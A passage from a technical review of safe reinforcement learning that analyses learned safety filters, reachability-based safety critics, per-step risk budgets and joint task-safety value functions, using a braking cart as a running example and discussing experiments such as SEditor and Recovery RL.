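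The override can still be wrong. The filter picks the action with the highest learned value, but the critic may underrate the best action by δ and overrate another by δ, so the true value of the filter's choice can be up to 2δ below the best. The override is safe if the best true value is above 2δ, and otherwise it may be fatal. For example, suppose δ is 10 and the true values are 15 for braking and -3 for steering. The critic could rate braking at 6 and steering at 7. Both ratings are below the threshold of 10, so the filter overrides the task policy and chooses steering, which has the higher rating.

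Raising the threshold doesn't change which action the filter picks when it overrides the task policy, but it can keep the task policy out of states where the override is unreliable. Since one step earns at most 1, a threshold of 3δ + 1 ensures that every accepted action leads to a state with a true value above 2δ. The first override after an accepted action is then safe, but it may lead to a state with a lower value, so a series of overrides can still end in failure.

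This problem disappears if every safe state has a value above 2δ. For a cart that acts 20 times per time unit, with γ = 0.99 and long episodes, no safe state has a value below about 68, so errors of up to about 30 would be harmless. But the true value at speed 1 drops from about 70 to about -97 as the cart passes p = 0.5. A neural network's output changes continuously, so it must be wrong by more than 80 on one side of that edge or the other. The errors are therefore largest where the filter has to separate safe states from unsafe ones. This may partly explain why Sue and colleagues needed a threshold of 90 on a soft robotic limb, although they attribute it to an inaccurate simulator.

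A designer can also measure the error by testing the learned safety policy. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) proposes a method for finding the smallest threshold correction that excludes every state from which the learned policy fails. Because that policy chooses the actions in the test, the correction also accounts for wrong overrides. The exact correction is hard to find, so the method estimates it from sampled states. According to *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), outlier errors can make the correction very large and the remaining safe set very small.

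*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore gives only a statistical guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, a state above the threshold has at most a small probability ε of being unsafe. This probability is for randomly sampled states, but a task policy drawn to the edge of the safe set visits a different set of states, and more of those may be unsafe.

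### The smallest distance to failure

These three works learn a different kind of value, from a field called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. The value of a state is the smallest distance to failure that the system will ever have if it behaves as safely as possible. If g(s) is the current distance, negative inside the failure set, the Q-function satisfies

Q(s, a) = min{g(s), max Q(s', a')},

where s' is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a'. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it peak harm.

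A cart at p = 0.3 and v = 1 can stop at 0.8, so its value is 0.2. From p = 0.6 it can stop at 1.1 at best, so its value is -0.1. The sign of the value marks the safe set without a growing penalty or a clock. The value also changes smoothly across the edge of the safe set, so a network can fit it more easily, and the network's errors are in units of distance. If those errors are at most 0.05, a threshold of 0.05 makes the cart brake 0.05 earlier. But there is no jump in value here to protect the override, because some safe states always have values below 2δ.

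This value also ranks the actions in irrecoverable states, where Zhang and colleagues' filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. For the cart, this means overshooting by as little as possible. Sue and colleagues' reward instead favours delaying the failure in these states.

The value is difficult to learn. Ordinary Q-learning relies on discounting, which makes each update a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two candidate value functions closer together by a fixed factor. Repeated updates therefore reach the same solution from any starting point. The equation above has no discounting and has many solutions. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) points out that any constant below the lowest possible distance satisfies it, so a critic that rates every state of the cart at -5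 would never change its estimates.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the version that most later work uses:

V(s) = (1 - γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s')}.

This update is a contraction, but mixing in the current distance makes states look safer than they are. For the cart at speed 1 and 20 steps per time unit, the value with γ = 0.99 stays positive up to about p = 0.53, and a cart starting there overshoots the limit by 0.03. With γ = 0.9, the value stays positive up to about p = 0.73. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the value's sign as marking the safe set only as γ approaches 1.

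A higher threshold can compensate. Akametalu and colleagues discount the distances slightly differently and prove that every state with a value above L(1 - e^(-λτ)) is safe, where L is the largest distance, λ is the discount rate and τ is a bound on the time until the closest approach to failure. For the cart, L is 1, τ is 2, and γ = 0.99 corresponds to a λ of about 0.2 per time unit. The threshold is then 0.33, and a cart at rest beyond p = 0.67 counts as unsafe. Much like the bounds on fixed penalties, the formula requires a time limit.

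Discounting can err towards caution rather than danger. If the system has to reach a target without failing on the way, discounting makes late arrivals count for less, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the discounted set contains only states from which the system can succeed.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, also look for an update that contracts without moving the edge. They multiply each future distance by a positive factor that shrinks with time, which leaves the sign of the distance unchanged. They prove their results for reaching a target and describe avoidance as analogous. For avoidance without a time limit, though, the shrinking factor brings the value of every safe state to exactly 0. A threshold could then no longer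 keep the system further from the edge, and an irrecoverable state that won't fail for a long time would have a value only just below 0.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a lookahead of many steps instead of one. The method records the worst safety signal over a random number of steps and only sometimes combines it with the critic's estimate for the state after that. One parameter keeps the update a contraction and another sets the average lookahead, so accuracy can improve without a loss of stability. On humanoid robots, this gave more accurate edges and margins than the one-step method. However, the critic evaluates a fixed policy and does not search for the safest one.

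In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) leave out discounting. Their critic gives each action a 0 if the system can stay safe afterwards and a 1 if it cannot. The equation for these values has several solutions. One rates everything as unsafe, and each of the others describes a set of states in which the system can stay forever without failing. To avoid the solution that rates everything as unsafe, they train the critic partly on states already known to be safe. In a pendulum test, their policy was almost perfectly safe and still varied its actions, whereas a discounted critic with γ = 0.9999 reached full safety only with high thresholds that left few actions available.

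### The probability of ever failing

In a random environment, safety is a matter of degree. Goodall and Belardinelli train their backup policy with a cost of 1 when the system fails and 0 at every other step. They do not discount this cost over time, so its expected total is the probability of ever failing. A policy that minimizes this probability is as safe as possible from every state, and the filter's threshold is a limit on that probability.

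Discounting would distort this probability. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps ahead would look like a 37 percent risk, and one 500 steps ahead would look like a 0.7 percent risk, low enough to pass a 1 percent threshold. Castellano and colleagues note that discounting is common in critics of this kind, including the one in Recovery RL.

Without it, the problem of multiple solutions returns, because if a critic estimates the risk as 1 everywhere, training never changes that estimate. The model-free version of Goodall and Belardinelli's method avoids this by learning a separate risk estimate for each number of remaining steps, up to a fixed horizon. They assume that if an action is too risky for the filter, its risk within the horizon is already above the filter's threshold.

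Many small risks add up over an episode, so a single limit on risk is not enough. Goodall and Belardinelli give each step its own limit and require the limits to sum to at most the total budget ε. If the budget is 10 percent over 1,000 steps, an equal split allows 0.01 percent per step. They state that the total risk then stays within ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε.

These conditions guarantee only that the total risk is at most 2ε, because they count the starting risk and the accepted actions separately. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the filter rejects the first proposed action. The backup policy's action fails with probability 0.099 and otherwise leads to a state where the backup policy carries no risk. The task policy then proposes an action with a risk of 0.049, and the filter accepts it because the limit for that step is 0.05. The total risk is 0.143. Reserving part of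 the budget for the starting risk would restore the stated guarantee.

### Which reward encourages retreat

The table gives the values of the three rewards for the cart at speed 1. The first row uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99 at the start of a long episode, and the other two rows use no discounting.

| Safety reward | p = 0.3 | Just before p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing penalty | 78 | 70 | -98 |
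| Smallest distance to failure | 0.2 | 0 | -0.1 |
| Probability of failing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the reward of Sue and colleagues rewards the safety policy for retreating further than safety requires. A cart at rest at p = 0.8 receives 0.2 per step if it stays and 1 per step in the middle of the track, so the best safety policy drives back to the middle. If the policy instead maximises the smallest distance to failure, retreating gains nothing, because the minimum already includes the current distance of 0.2 and no later position can raise it. This measure still favours early braking. From p = 0 and v = 1, braking fully gives 0.5, while stopping just short of the limit gives almost 0. If the policy minimises the probability of failing, all courses that never fail are equally good, and in a random environment retreating helps only as far as it lowers the risk.

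Rewarding the safety policy for retreating increases its conflict with a task that moves the cart to the limit, because each override pushes the cart back harder than necessary. The filter reduces this effect by returning control as soon as it accepts a proposed action, but a higher threshold makes the override last longer. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their design can deadlock when the task and safety conflict strongly.

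The proof would also work if every step outside the failure set earned the same small reward, which would remove the incentive to retreat. But all safe states would then have the same value at any given time, so raising the threshold could no longer gradually widen the margin to the edge.

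## Proofs about the combined system

The filtering theorem of Sue and colleagues shows that the filter keeps any task policy safe, but not how much task reward the combined system can still earn. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a task policy trained through an ideal filter, on task reward alone, can match the return of the best policy that never fails.

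### The separation theorem

Call an action safe if every state it might lead to is in the safe set. A *perfect filter* does two things in every state of the safe set:

- It always outputs a safe action.
- It leaves the proposed action unchanged if that action is already safe.

The theorem shows that two problems have the same best achievable return from every state in the safe set. In the first, a designer who knows which actions are safe looks for the best policy that uses only those actions. In the second, an ordinary learner that knows nothing about safety maximizes task return in the filtered environment.

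The proof shows that the best return in the filtered environment equals the best return of any safe policy without the filter. In the filtered environment, the system executes only safe actions, so every policy there behaves identically to some safe policy without the filter. The best filtered return therefore can't exceed the best safe return. Conversely, the best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter changes none of them and its return stays the same. This means the best filtered return can't be lower than the best safe return either.

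Oh and colleagues write the argument as an equation. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter executes when the policy proposes a, the best value in the filtered environment satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s')] }.

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so the equation is the same as one that maximizes over safe actions only. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, it has a single solution. The result also covers imperfect training, because a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe return when it runs with the filter.

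Suppose the cart's filter picks the safe action closest to the proposal, and the task policy always proposes full acceleration. The filter brakes the cart at p = 0.5, which produces the best safe behaviour even though the task policy has never learned to brake. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues trained a task policy through a filter built from a ground-truth safety function. The policy reached a return of -219.40, compared with -219.37 for the analytically optimal controller.

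The theorem doesn't restrict which safe action the filter substitutes, but the choice affects how much the task policy has to learn. If the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with full braking, a cart at rest at the limit starts to reverse, the task policy pushes it forward again, and the cart oscillates. The best task policy avoids this by proposing zero acceleration at the limit, which the filter accepts.

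The same reasoning applies to the robot that Wang and colleagues saw moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. If the filter is perfect and a safe detour earns more reward, moving back and forth can't be the best policy in the filtered environment. Either the filter blocked the detour or training settled on a worse policy. The theorem guarantees convergence only for algorithms that already converge in ordinary environments, and it doesn't guarantee that a neural network finds the best policy.

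### What happens when a condition fails

The rewards must be bounded so that returns are finite, but they can be positive or negative. The environment's rules must not change over time.

The theorem covers only episodes that start in the safe set. From any other state, no policy can rule out failure, and even a perfect filter has no safe action to output. When Zhang and colleagues drew the cart's starting position and speed evenly between -1 and 1, 350 of 4,096 starts were irrecoverable, close to the one in twelve expected from the braking formula.

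The definition of a safe action is strict when outcomes are random, because it covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. A disturbance of limited size only makes the safe set smaller. If the disturbance can be arbitrarily large, as with normally distributed noise, there may be no safe actions, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

The filter must also permit the whole safe set. If it keeps the system in a smaller set, the proof still shows that the task policy can reach the best return available inside that smaller set. A filter that stops the cart at 0.9 instead of 1 reduces reward by 0.1 per step after the cart arrives, or by about 10 in discounted return.

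If the filter permits too much, the system is unsafe, and training makes the problem worse. Suppose the filter wrongly places the limit at 1.05. The best task policy then parks the cart at 1.05, because it earns 0.05 more per step there. A cart moving at random would rarely enter the small region that the filter wrongly permits, but the trained cart goes there in every episode.

Before each step, one of the filters that Oh and colleagues tested simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated car almost comes to a stop. This filter had no violations, as the theory predicts. But it can reject actions from which a better fallback could have saved the car, so the theorem does not guarantee that this filter allows the best safe return. Their other filter, which relied on a learned value function, allowed some violations.

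### When the filter is still learning

Training both policies together violates the condition that the filter is fixed. After a filter update, earlier data come from an environment that no longer exists.

Zhang and colleagues hold the filter fixed during each task-policy update and train the task policy only on fresh rollouts. Each update therefore improves the policy for the current filter, and the next filter update changes the problem slightly. They apply the separation theorem to a perfect filter and state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the learned filter.

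If the filter eventually becomes perfect and stops changing, the theorem applies from then on, provided the task policy is still exploring enough to adapt. The theorem doesn't show that the filter will reach that point, and a task policy that rarely comes near failure may not supply the data the filter needs.

On the cart, the changing filter seems to have done little harm. When Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new task policy through it, the return was -221.09, compared with -220.64 when both learned together. Leaving the filter out of the task policy's training did more harm, lowering the return to -230.45 and the share of safe episodes to 97.52 percent. They suggest that this task policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the stored data and made it harder to learn a good filter.

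### Running the task policy without the filter

The theorem also requires the same filter at deployment. Without it, the task policy that always proposes full acceleration drives the cart from p = 0 through the limit at a speed of about 1.4. Training did not teach the policy to brake, because at p = 0.5 and v = 1 the filter brakes the cart whether the policy proposes +1 or -1.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose SAILR, a method for training a task policy that can later run without a safety filter. During training, the filter overrides a proposed action if its estimated risk of failure exceeds that of a backup policy's action by more than a set amount. For the task policy's training, each override counts as the end of the episode and brings a penalty. An ordinary learning algorithm can then maximize task reward minus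 these penalties.

This makes it safer to remove the filter, as a short argument shows. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each override incurs a penalty of 1. Any policy that sometimes triggers an override can be changed to follow the backup policy at those moments instead, and the backup policy's own actions never trigger one. The changed policy avoids the penalty and loses no reward, because all later rewards are at least 0. Therefore, if the learned policy is within ε of the best, its discounted probability of triggering an override is at most ε.

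Until the first override, the policy behaves the same with or without the filter. Removing the filter therefore raises the risk of failure by at most the probability of an override. Discounting weakens the bound for late overrides. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the chance of an override in the first 100 steps could be as high as 2.7 percent.

The task policy's objective again includes a safety term, but a more convenient one than a penalty for failure. In line with the advice of Massiani and colleagues, the penalty applies when the policy proposes a dangerous action, so discounting doesn't shrink it over the delay before a crash.

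The argument fails if task rewards are negative. At -1 per step, a policy that continues forever has a return of -100, while one that triggers an override immediately receives only the penalty of 1. The best policy would therefore be to trigger an override as soon as possible. RECREG has the same weakness.

### Spending a risk budget

RECREG divides its total risk budget into a limit for each step. For tasks without a fixed length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest limits inversely proportional to the square of the step number. The first step then gets 61 percent of the budget, the tenth 0.6 percent and the hundredth 0.006 percent, so the filter allows almost no risk per step once a machine has run for a long time.

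They find an equal split too cautious in practice and describe a running budget instead. After each step, the system subtracts from the budget only the risk of failing at that step and carries the rest forward. Subtracting the action's entire future risk would count the same danger again at later steps.

The running budget can allow too much risk, however. Suppose it is 10 percent, and a proposed action is equally likely to lead to either of two states. In one, the backup policy fails 18 percent of the time, and in the other it never fails. The action's risk is 9 percent, so the filter accepts it. Nothing can fail at this step, so the budget stays at 10 percent. If the system reaches the harmless state, the filter can accept another action with a risk of 9 percent. The total risk is then half of 18 percent plus half of 9 percent, or 13.5 percent. ProbShield, a method that Goodall and Belardinelli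 use for comparison, prevents this by dividing the budget among the possible next states, but it gives the learner a more complicated set of actions.

### Giving rejected actions a value of zero

RECREG also changes how the task policy learns from overrides. In the filtered environment, a rejected proposal is worth as much as the action that replaces it. Goodall and Belardinelli instead use

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s', a')] if the filter accepts a, and Q(s, a) = 0 if it rejects a.

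Setting the value of rejected actions to zero is meant to prevent the task policy from getting stuck on unsafe ones. Early in training, the filter may let an unsafe action through, and the task policy may learn that it earns a high reward. Once the filter rejects that action, the zero value discourages the task policy from proposing it. If task rewards are positive, a cart at p = 0.5 and v = 1 learns that proposing +1 is worth 0 and proposing -1 is worth more, so it learns to brake by itself.

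Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task policy's values converge to the best values achievable using only actions the filter accepts. The safety policy's values first converge to the lowest possible risks. The filter's decisions then stop changing, so the task policy learns in a fixed problem. The risk limit must also be the same at every step for the problem to be fixed. Otherwise, the filter may accept an action early in an episode and reject it later, and the Q-table does not distinguish between time steps.

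The proof also assumes that training tries every action in every state infinitely often, but the filter is there to block some of those actions. This conflict matters little for the filter in the version of RECREG that is given the environment's probabilities, because it can calculate the risks directly. In the version without them, the safety policy has to learn the risks from experience. Its cost estimates start at zero in the proof, as if every action were safe, so it can learn that an action is unsafe only through failures. If the filter then becomes too strict, it blocks the actions that would provide the data to correct it.

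### Why negative task rewards break the rule

Goodall and Belardinelli require task rewards to be non-negative. Accepted actions then have values of at least 0, so a rejected action can at best tie with an accepted one. The policy can break ties in favour of accepted actions.

With a reward of -1 per step, the order is reversed. If γ = 0.99, an accepted action followed by accepted actions forever has a value of -100, while a rejected action has a value of 0. The task policy therefore gets a higher return by proposing actions that the filter rejects. The filter still keeps the system as safe as before, but the safety policy now chooses the actions.

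The effect spreads to states where the filter would accept every action. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal 20 steps away, and it could reach a dangerous state, where the filter rejects an action, in 5 steps. Going to the goal has a value of -18.2, but going to the dangerous state and proposing the rejected action appears to have a value of only -4.9. The robot therefore heads for the dangerous state, as it would whenever the nearest rejected action is closer than the goal. The update converges whatever the sign of the rewards, so the training curves may not reveal that the learned values are wrong.

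### Shifting the rewards

Adding a constant c to every reward can make all the rewards non-negative. If the task never ends, this adds c/(1 - γ) to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if all episodes have the same fixed length.

If the policy can influence when an episode ends, adding a constant c to every reward can change the task. A robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal earns more on a route of 10 steps than on one of 50. If c is 2, it gains 1 per step, so the longer route earns more and never arriving earns the most. If c is 1, all rewards are 0 and every route is equally good. The designer can restore the original ranking by adding c/(1 - γ) instead of c at the last step of an episode, which makes up for the additions of c that the policy misses by finishing early.

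A simpler approach is to leave the rewards alone and lower the value of rejected actions. If the smallest reward, r_min, is negative, no sequence of accepted actions can be worth less than r_min/(1 - γ). Giving rejected actions this value, which is -100 for r_min = -1 and γ = 0.99, ensures that they are never valued above accepted ones. The update still converges because the convergence proof works for any constant.

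One of the tasks in the RECREG paper violates the condition. In Media Streaming, a data buffer must not run empty during a 40-step episode. At each step, the policy refills it either quickly or slowly, and each quick refill lowers the return by 1. Goodall and Belardinelli report returns of about -21 to -23 for their method on this task, but they mention neither a shift nor the violated condition.

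On this task, the wrong values happen to produce sensible behaviour. Slow refilling has a value of 0 in every state, whether or not the filter accepts it, and an accepted quick refill has a value of -1, so the task policy should always propose slow refilling. The filter overrides it with quick refilling only when the buffer runs low, which is close to the task's goal. Good results on Media Streaming are therefore no evidence that the rule works with negative rewards in general.

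Adding 1 to each reward would have met the condition without changing the task, because every episode has 40 steps. Slow refilling would then earn 1 and quick refilling 0. In a state where the filter rejects slow refilling, a quick refill would have a positive value because of later rewards, so the task policy would learn to propose it without help from the filter.

### Which policy the safety critic evaluates

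The risk of an action depends on which policy acts afterwards. RECREG's critic estimates the risk if the safety policy takes over after the proposed action. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk if the current mixture of the two policies continues, with the task policy acting whenever the filter allows it. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL's approach can make the filter reject actions that the safety policy could still have made safe.

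Suppose a half-trained filter still lets some fatal accelerations through near the cart's limit. At p = 0.3 and v = 1, the safety policy can stop the cart at p = 0.8, so the risk is 0 if it takes over. But if the mixture continues, the cart crashes in, say, 20 percent of runs. With a risk limit of 5 percent, a critic that estimates the mixture's risk makes the filter intervene at p = 0.3 because of mistakes the filter makes later. The permitted region shrinks, although the cart could have gone further before braking.

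If outcomes are certain and the filter is perfect, the two critics agree about every action in the safe set, because the mixture never fails either. When the filter tolerates some risk, the critics can disagree even after training. For example, a route might have ten junctions. At each one, the task policy proposes a shortcut with a 1 percent risk of failure, the safety policy would take a safe detour, and the filter's risk limit is 5 percent.

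A critic of the safety policy rates every shortcut at 1 percent risk, so the filter accepts all ten and the total risk is 9.6 percent. A critic of the mixture also counts the shortcuts that the task policy will take later, so it rates the fifth-last shortcut at 4.9 percent and any earlier one at 5.9 percent. The filter therefore accepts only the last five, and the total risk is 4.9 percent.

The mixture's critic permits less in this example, but it keeps the total risk below 5 percent without a separate budget. RECREG would have to divide that 5 percent among the junctions. With an equal split, each junction gets 0.5 percent and the filter rejects every shortcut. Even the best split allows only four shortcuts, since each needs a limit above 1 percent. Whether RECREG's critic leads to fewer overrides therefore depends on how the designer sets the limits.

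A more general advantage of RECREG's choice is that the risk estimates don't depend on the task policy. If the critic evaluates the mixture, every change in the task policy changes the filter, and therefore the environment the task policy learns in. In the example, if the task policy learned to take the last few detours, the filter would suddenly accept earlier shortcuts. Given enough data, a critic of the safety policy can converge regardless of what the task policy learns, and the proof for RECREG relies on this.

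### One value function for both rewards

Rao and colleagues train a single policy instead of using a filter to switch between policies. They criticize such filters for intervening only near the edge of the safe set, which leads to jerky corrections if the task policy keeps trying to cross it. Their policy picks the action with the highest *joint value*, which is roughly the smaller of the action's task value and its safety value.

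Leaving out the adversarial disturbances that their version allows for, the update is

Q(s, a) = (1 - γ) min{r, g} + γ min{r + E[max Q(s', a')], S(s, a)}.

Here g is the distance to failure and S is the safety value, based on the smallest distance to failure along the way. When the task terms are smaller, this is ordinary Q-learning. When S is smaller, it caps the joint value, so more task reward doesn't raise the action's value.

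The smaller of two numbers is useful only if both are on similar scales. With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, task values can reach 100, while the cart's distance to the limit is never more than 1. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the distance by a factor K. The table shows how this changes the choice between three actions with made-up values.

| Action | Task value | Safety value | Joint value, K = 1 | Joint value, K = 1,000 |
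|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Brake hard | 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Accelerate | 90 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -100 |

Without scaling, the policy brakes hard because only the safety values affect its choice. With K = 1,000, it brakes gently, which is the safe action with the higher task value. It avoids accelerating in both cases because multiplying the safety value doesn't change its sign. A factor that is too small therefore tends to reduce task return before it reduces safety, whereas a penalty for failure that is too small makes the policy unsafe.

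This method also depends on non-negative task rewards. With K = 1,000, subtracting 170 from every task value in the table gives joint values of -90 for gentle braking, -110 for hard braking and -100 for accelerating. Gentle braking still has the highest value, but if it weren't available, the policy would accelerate towards the limit. Rao and colleagues assume non-negative rewards "w.l.o.g." (without loss of generality), which is true for tasks where shifting all rewards by a constant is harmless.

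### How large the scaling factor has to be

Rao and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best safe task return if K is at least

(2 - γ)R / ((1 - γ)δ),

where R is the largest task reward. The margin δ is the smallest unscaled safety value that any policy consistent with their safety conditions has anywhere in the safe set. With a K this large, the safety value never caps the task value of a safe action.

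The cart doesn't meet this condition, because at rest exactly at the limit it is safe but has a margin of 0. So δ is 0 and no finite K is enough. For such cases, Rao and colleagues bound the loss for a finite K by comparing the best safe policy with the best policy that keeps a positive margin when started from any safe state. The cart has no such policy, because it can't have a positive margin when it starts at the limit.

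If the cart's positions lie on a grid and the last safe one is 0.95, δ can be at most 0.05. Shifting the cart's task rewards by 3 puts them between 0 and 2 inside the limits. With γ = 0.99, K must then be at least 4,040. The method uses the same discount factor for task and safety, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted safety value is still positive for some irrecoverable states, which violates an assumption of the proof. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the edge closer to its true position but raises the required K to at least 40,040. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that large discount factors can make training unstable and advise setting K as high as is practical.

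### Why the safety value has to learn faster

The joint value determines the policy, and the safety value evaluates that policy and in turn caps the joint value. Repeated updates of the joint value converge if the safety value is fixed, and repeated updates of the safety value converge if the policy is fixed. These results don't guarantee convergence when both values change. If two actions have almost the same joint value, a tiny update can change which one the policy picks, and the safety value of the whole policy can then jump.

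Rao and colleagues therefore use larger learning steps for the safety value than for the joint value, and let the ratio between the two step sizes go to infinity. For example, the steps could be n^(-0.6) for the safety value and n^(-0.9) for the joint value, where n is the number of updates. The safety value's steps are then 8 times as large after 1,000 updates and 63 times as large after a million. The policy stays almost fixed while the safety value learns, so the safety value can become accurate for the current policy before that policy changes much. If the joint value learned faster, the policy could stop braking at some place on the track while the safety value there still described the old policy, which braked in time.

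Like Recovery RL's critic, this safety value evaluates the policy that actually acts. It can therefore mark a state as unsafe just because the current policy would handle it badly, and the region it marks as safe can grow as the policy improves. The proof shows that if the joint values already nearly separate safe actions from unsafe ones, they move closer to a correct separation and stay there. It doesn't show that the safe region will grow from every starting point. The proof of the best task return also assumes that training ends up near a correct separation. Neither an untrained system nor JointSAC, the neural-network version of the method, has such a guarantee.

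## Simulation experiments on policies trained together

The proofs assume exact values, and most also assume a filter that no longer changes. Neither assumption holds when neural networks learn both policies at once, so experiments are needed to measure how well the combination works. The earliest designs switched between the two policies or let one policy edit the other's actions.

### Switching and editing before 2025

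Recovery RL (2020) switches. Its task policy learns from task reward, and its recovery policy learns to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk. The estimate comes from a safety critic. Wang and colleagues, who use the same kind of critic, give its update as

Q(s, a) = c + (1 - c) γ E[Q(s', a')],

where c is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere.

Recovery RL's safety critic starts from recorded examples of violations, which seems to have made it robust. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani tested eight methods on simulated navigation tasks in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), while an attacker interfered with a growing share of the actions. All the existing methods were safe without attacks. Recovery RL held up best among them under heavy attack, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that its examples of violations explain this. Their own method did better still.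 It first trains an adversary to cause as many violations as possible, then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as it can. The adversary's critic, which has deliberately been shown many violations, serves as the safety critic.

SEditor (2022) needs no recorded data. Yu and colleagues train its task policy and its editor from scratch at the same time. The task policy tries to maximize the task value Q of the action that the system executes after editing. If â is the proposal and a is the edited action, the editor maximizes

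λ Q_c(s, a) - max{0, Q(s, â) - Q(s, a)}.

Q_c is the safety value, learned from a reward of -1 for each violation. The subtracted term is the task value lost through the edit, or zero if none is lost. The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on two car-racing tasks and twelve tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles. They allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a limit fifty times stricter than the one in the benchmark's original experiments, and trained every method nine times. They scored each method by dividing its task result by that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no safety measures. If a method exceeded the violation limit, they reduced its score in proportion, so a method with ten times the allowed violations kept a tenth of its score.

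SEditor averaged a score of 1.10. A single SAC policy with a Lagrange multiplier averaged 0.67, using a network twice the usual size to match SEditor's two networks. Two other Lagrangian methods, FOCOPS and PPO-Lag, scored 0.11 and 0.04, but both learn only from fresh data and probably needed more than the 5 million steps that most tasks allowed.

Scores above 1 are possible because SAC did badly on some tasks. In one racing task, its car often left the track and got lost, while the penalty for leaving the track kept the other methods' cars on course. The safety reward therefore helped the task policy in that task. If each task's score were capped at 1, SEditor's average would be about 0.95, so its lead over the single policy doesn't depend on SAC's failures.

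Judging by the robots' paths, SEditor's lead seems to come from better exploration. On one map, the single policy had learned to avoid obstacles a tenth of the way through training, but it stayed in a small area and took a long time to find the goal. SEditor's robot soon explored the gaps between obstacles, because the editor redirected unsafe proposals instead of penalizing the task policy for making them.

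Yu and colleagues also replaced the lost task value in the editor's objective with the distance between the proposed and edited actions. This made little difference in Safety Gym, but in the racing task with obstacles the car hardly improved. Two similar actions can have very different task values. For example, a slight turn of the wheel may determine which side of an obstacle the car passes on.

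SEditor's violation rate sometimes oscillated around the target. Yu and colleagues attributed this to new obstacle layouts in every episode and to networks forgetting safe behavior they had learned earlier as they learned new safe behavior.

### Back-and-forth motion and a reward for imitating recovery

The adversarial phenomenon, in which a robot keeps moving back and forth in front of an obstacle, can occur even when the task and safety policies do not learn at the same time. Wang and colleagues train their policies in sequence. First, a critic learns how often a random exploration policy fails. The recovery policy then learns from a reward of -Q at every step, where Q is the critic's risk estimate. The critic and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns, so changes in them cannot cause the back-and-forth motion.

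To reduce it, Wang and colleagues add an auxiliary reward to the task reward r:

r + α f(Q(s, a)) (a · a_rec).

Here a is the task policy's proposed action, a_rec is the recovery action and α sets the strength of the extra term. The function f rises from near 0 at low risk to 1 at high risk, so the term matters only near danger. The dot product is positive if the two actions point the same way and negative if they are opposed. For example, when the risk is high and the recovery action is -1 (full reverse), the term subtracts α if the task policy proposes +1 and adds α if it proposes -1.

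They prove that for a single step, as α grows without limit, the best proposal in a risky state is exactly the recovery action. The proof assumes a measure of closeness that peaks at the recovery action, but the dot product keeps growing with the size of the proposal. If the recovery action is -0.3, proposing -1 earns more reward than proposing -0.3. The task policy therefore learns the direction of the recovery action from this reward, but not its size.

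In the main test, a robot moved among obstacles to randomly placed targets. The table gives the average reward and cost over ten test runs for the trained task policies with the overrides switched off.

| How the task policy trained | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| With overrides | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| With overrides and auxiliary reward, sigmoid f | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| With overrides and auxiliary reward, Gaussian f | 22.6 | 5.8 |

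Depending on f, the auxiliary reward cut the cost by 46 or 28 percent and the task reward by 6 or 5 percent. The task policy clearly learned to keep its distance from obstacles. The table does not show that the back-and-forth motion stopped, because its results come from runs without overrides, where no recovery policy pushes the robot back. During training, when the overrides were on, the ratio of average reward to average cost rose only from 2.56 to about 2.67. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the robot got stuck.

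A task policy trained with the auxiliary reward alone became safer over time than one trained without safety measures, but it still needed overrides to stay safe throughout training.

This cycling may not be common. Rahman and colleagues expected two separate policies to be prone to such deadlocks and searched 100,000 test episodes for cycles, looking 20 steps ahead. They found none in their own method or in the methods they compared it with, including Recovery RL. This search could have missed cycles longer than 20 steps, and the layout of the obstacles probably also affects whether cycles occur.

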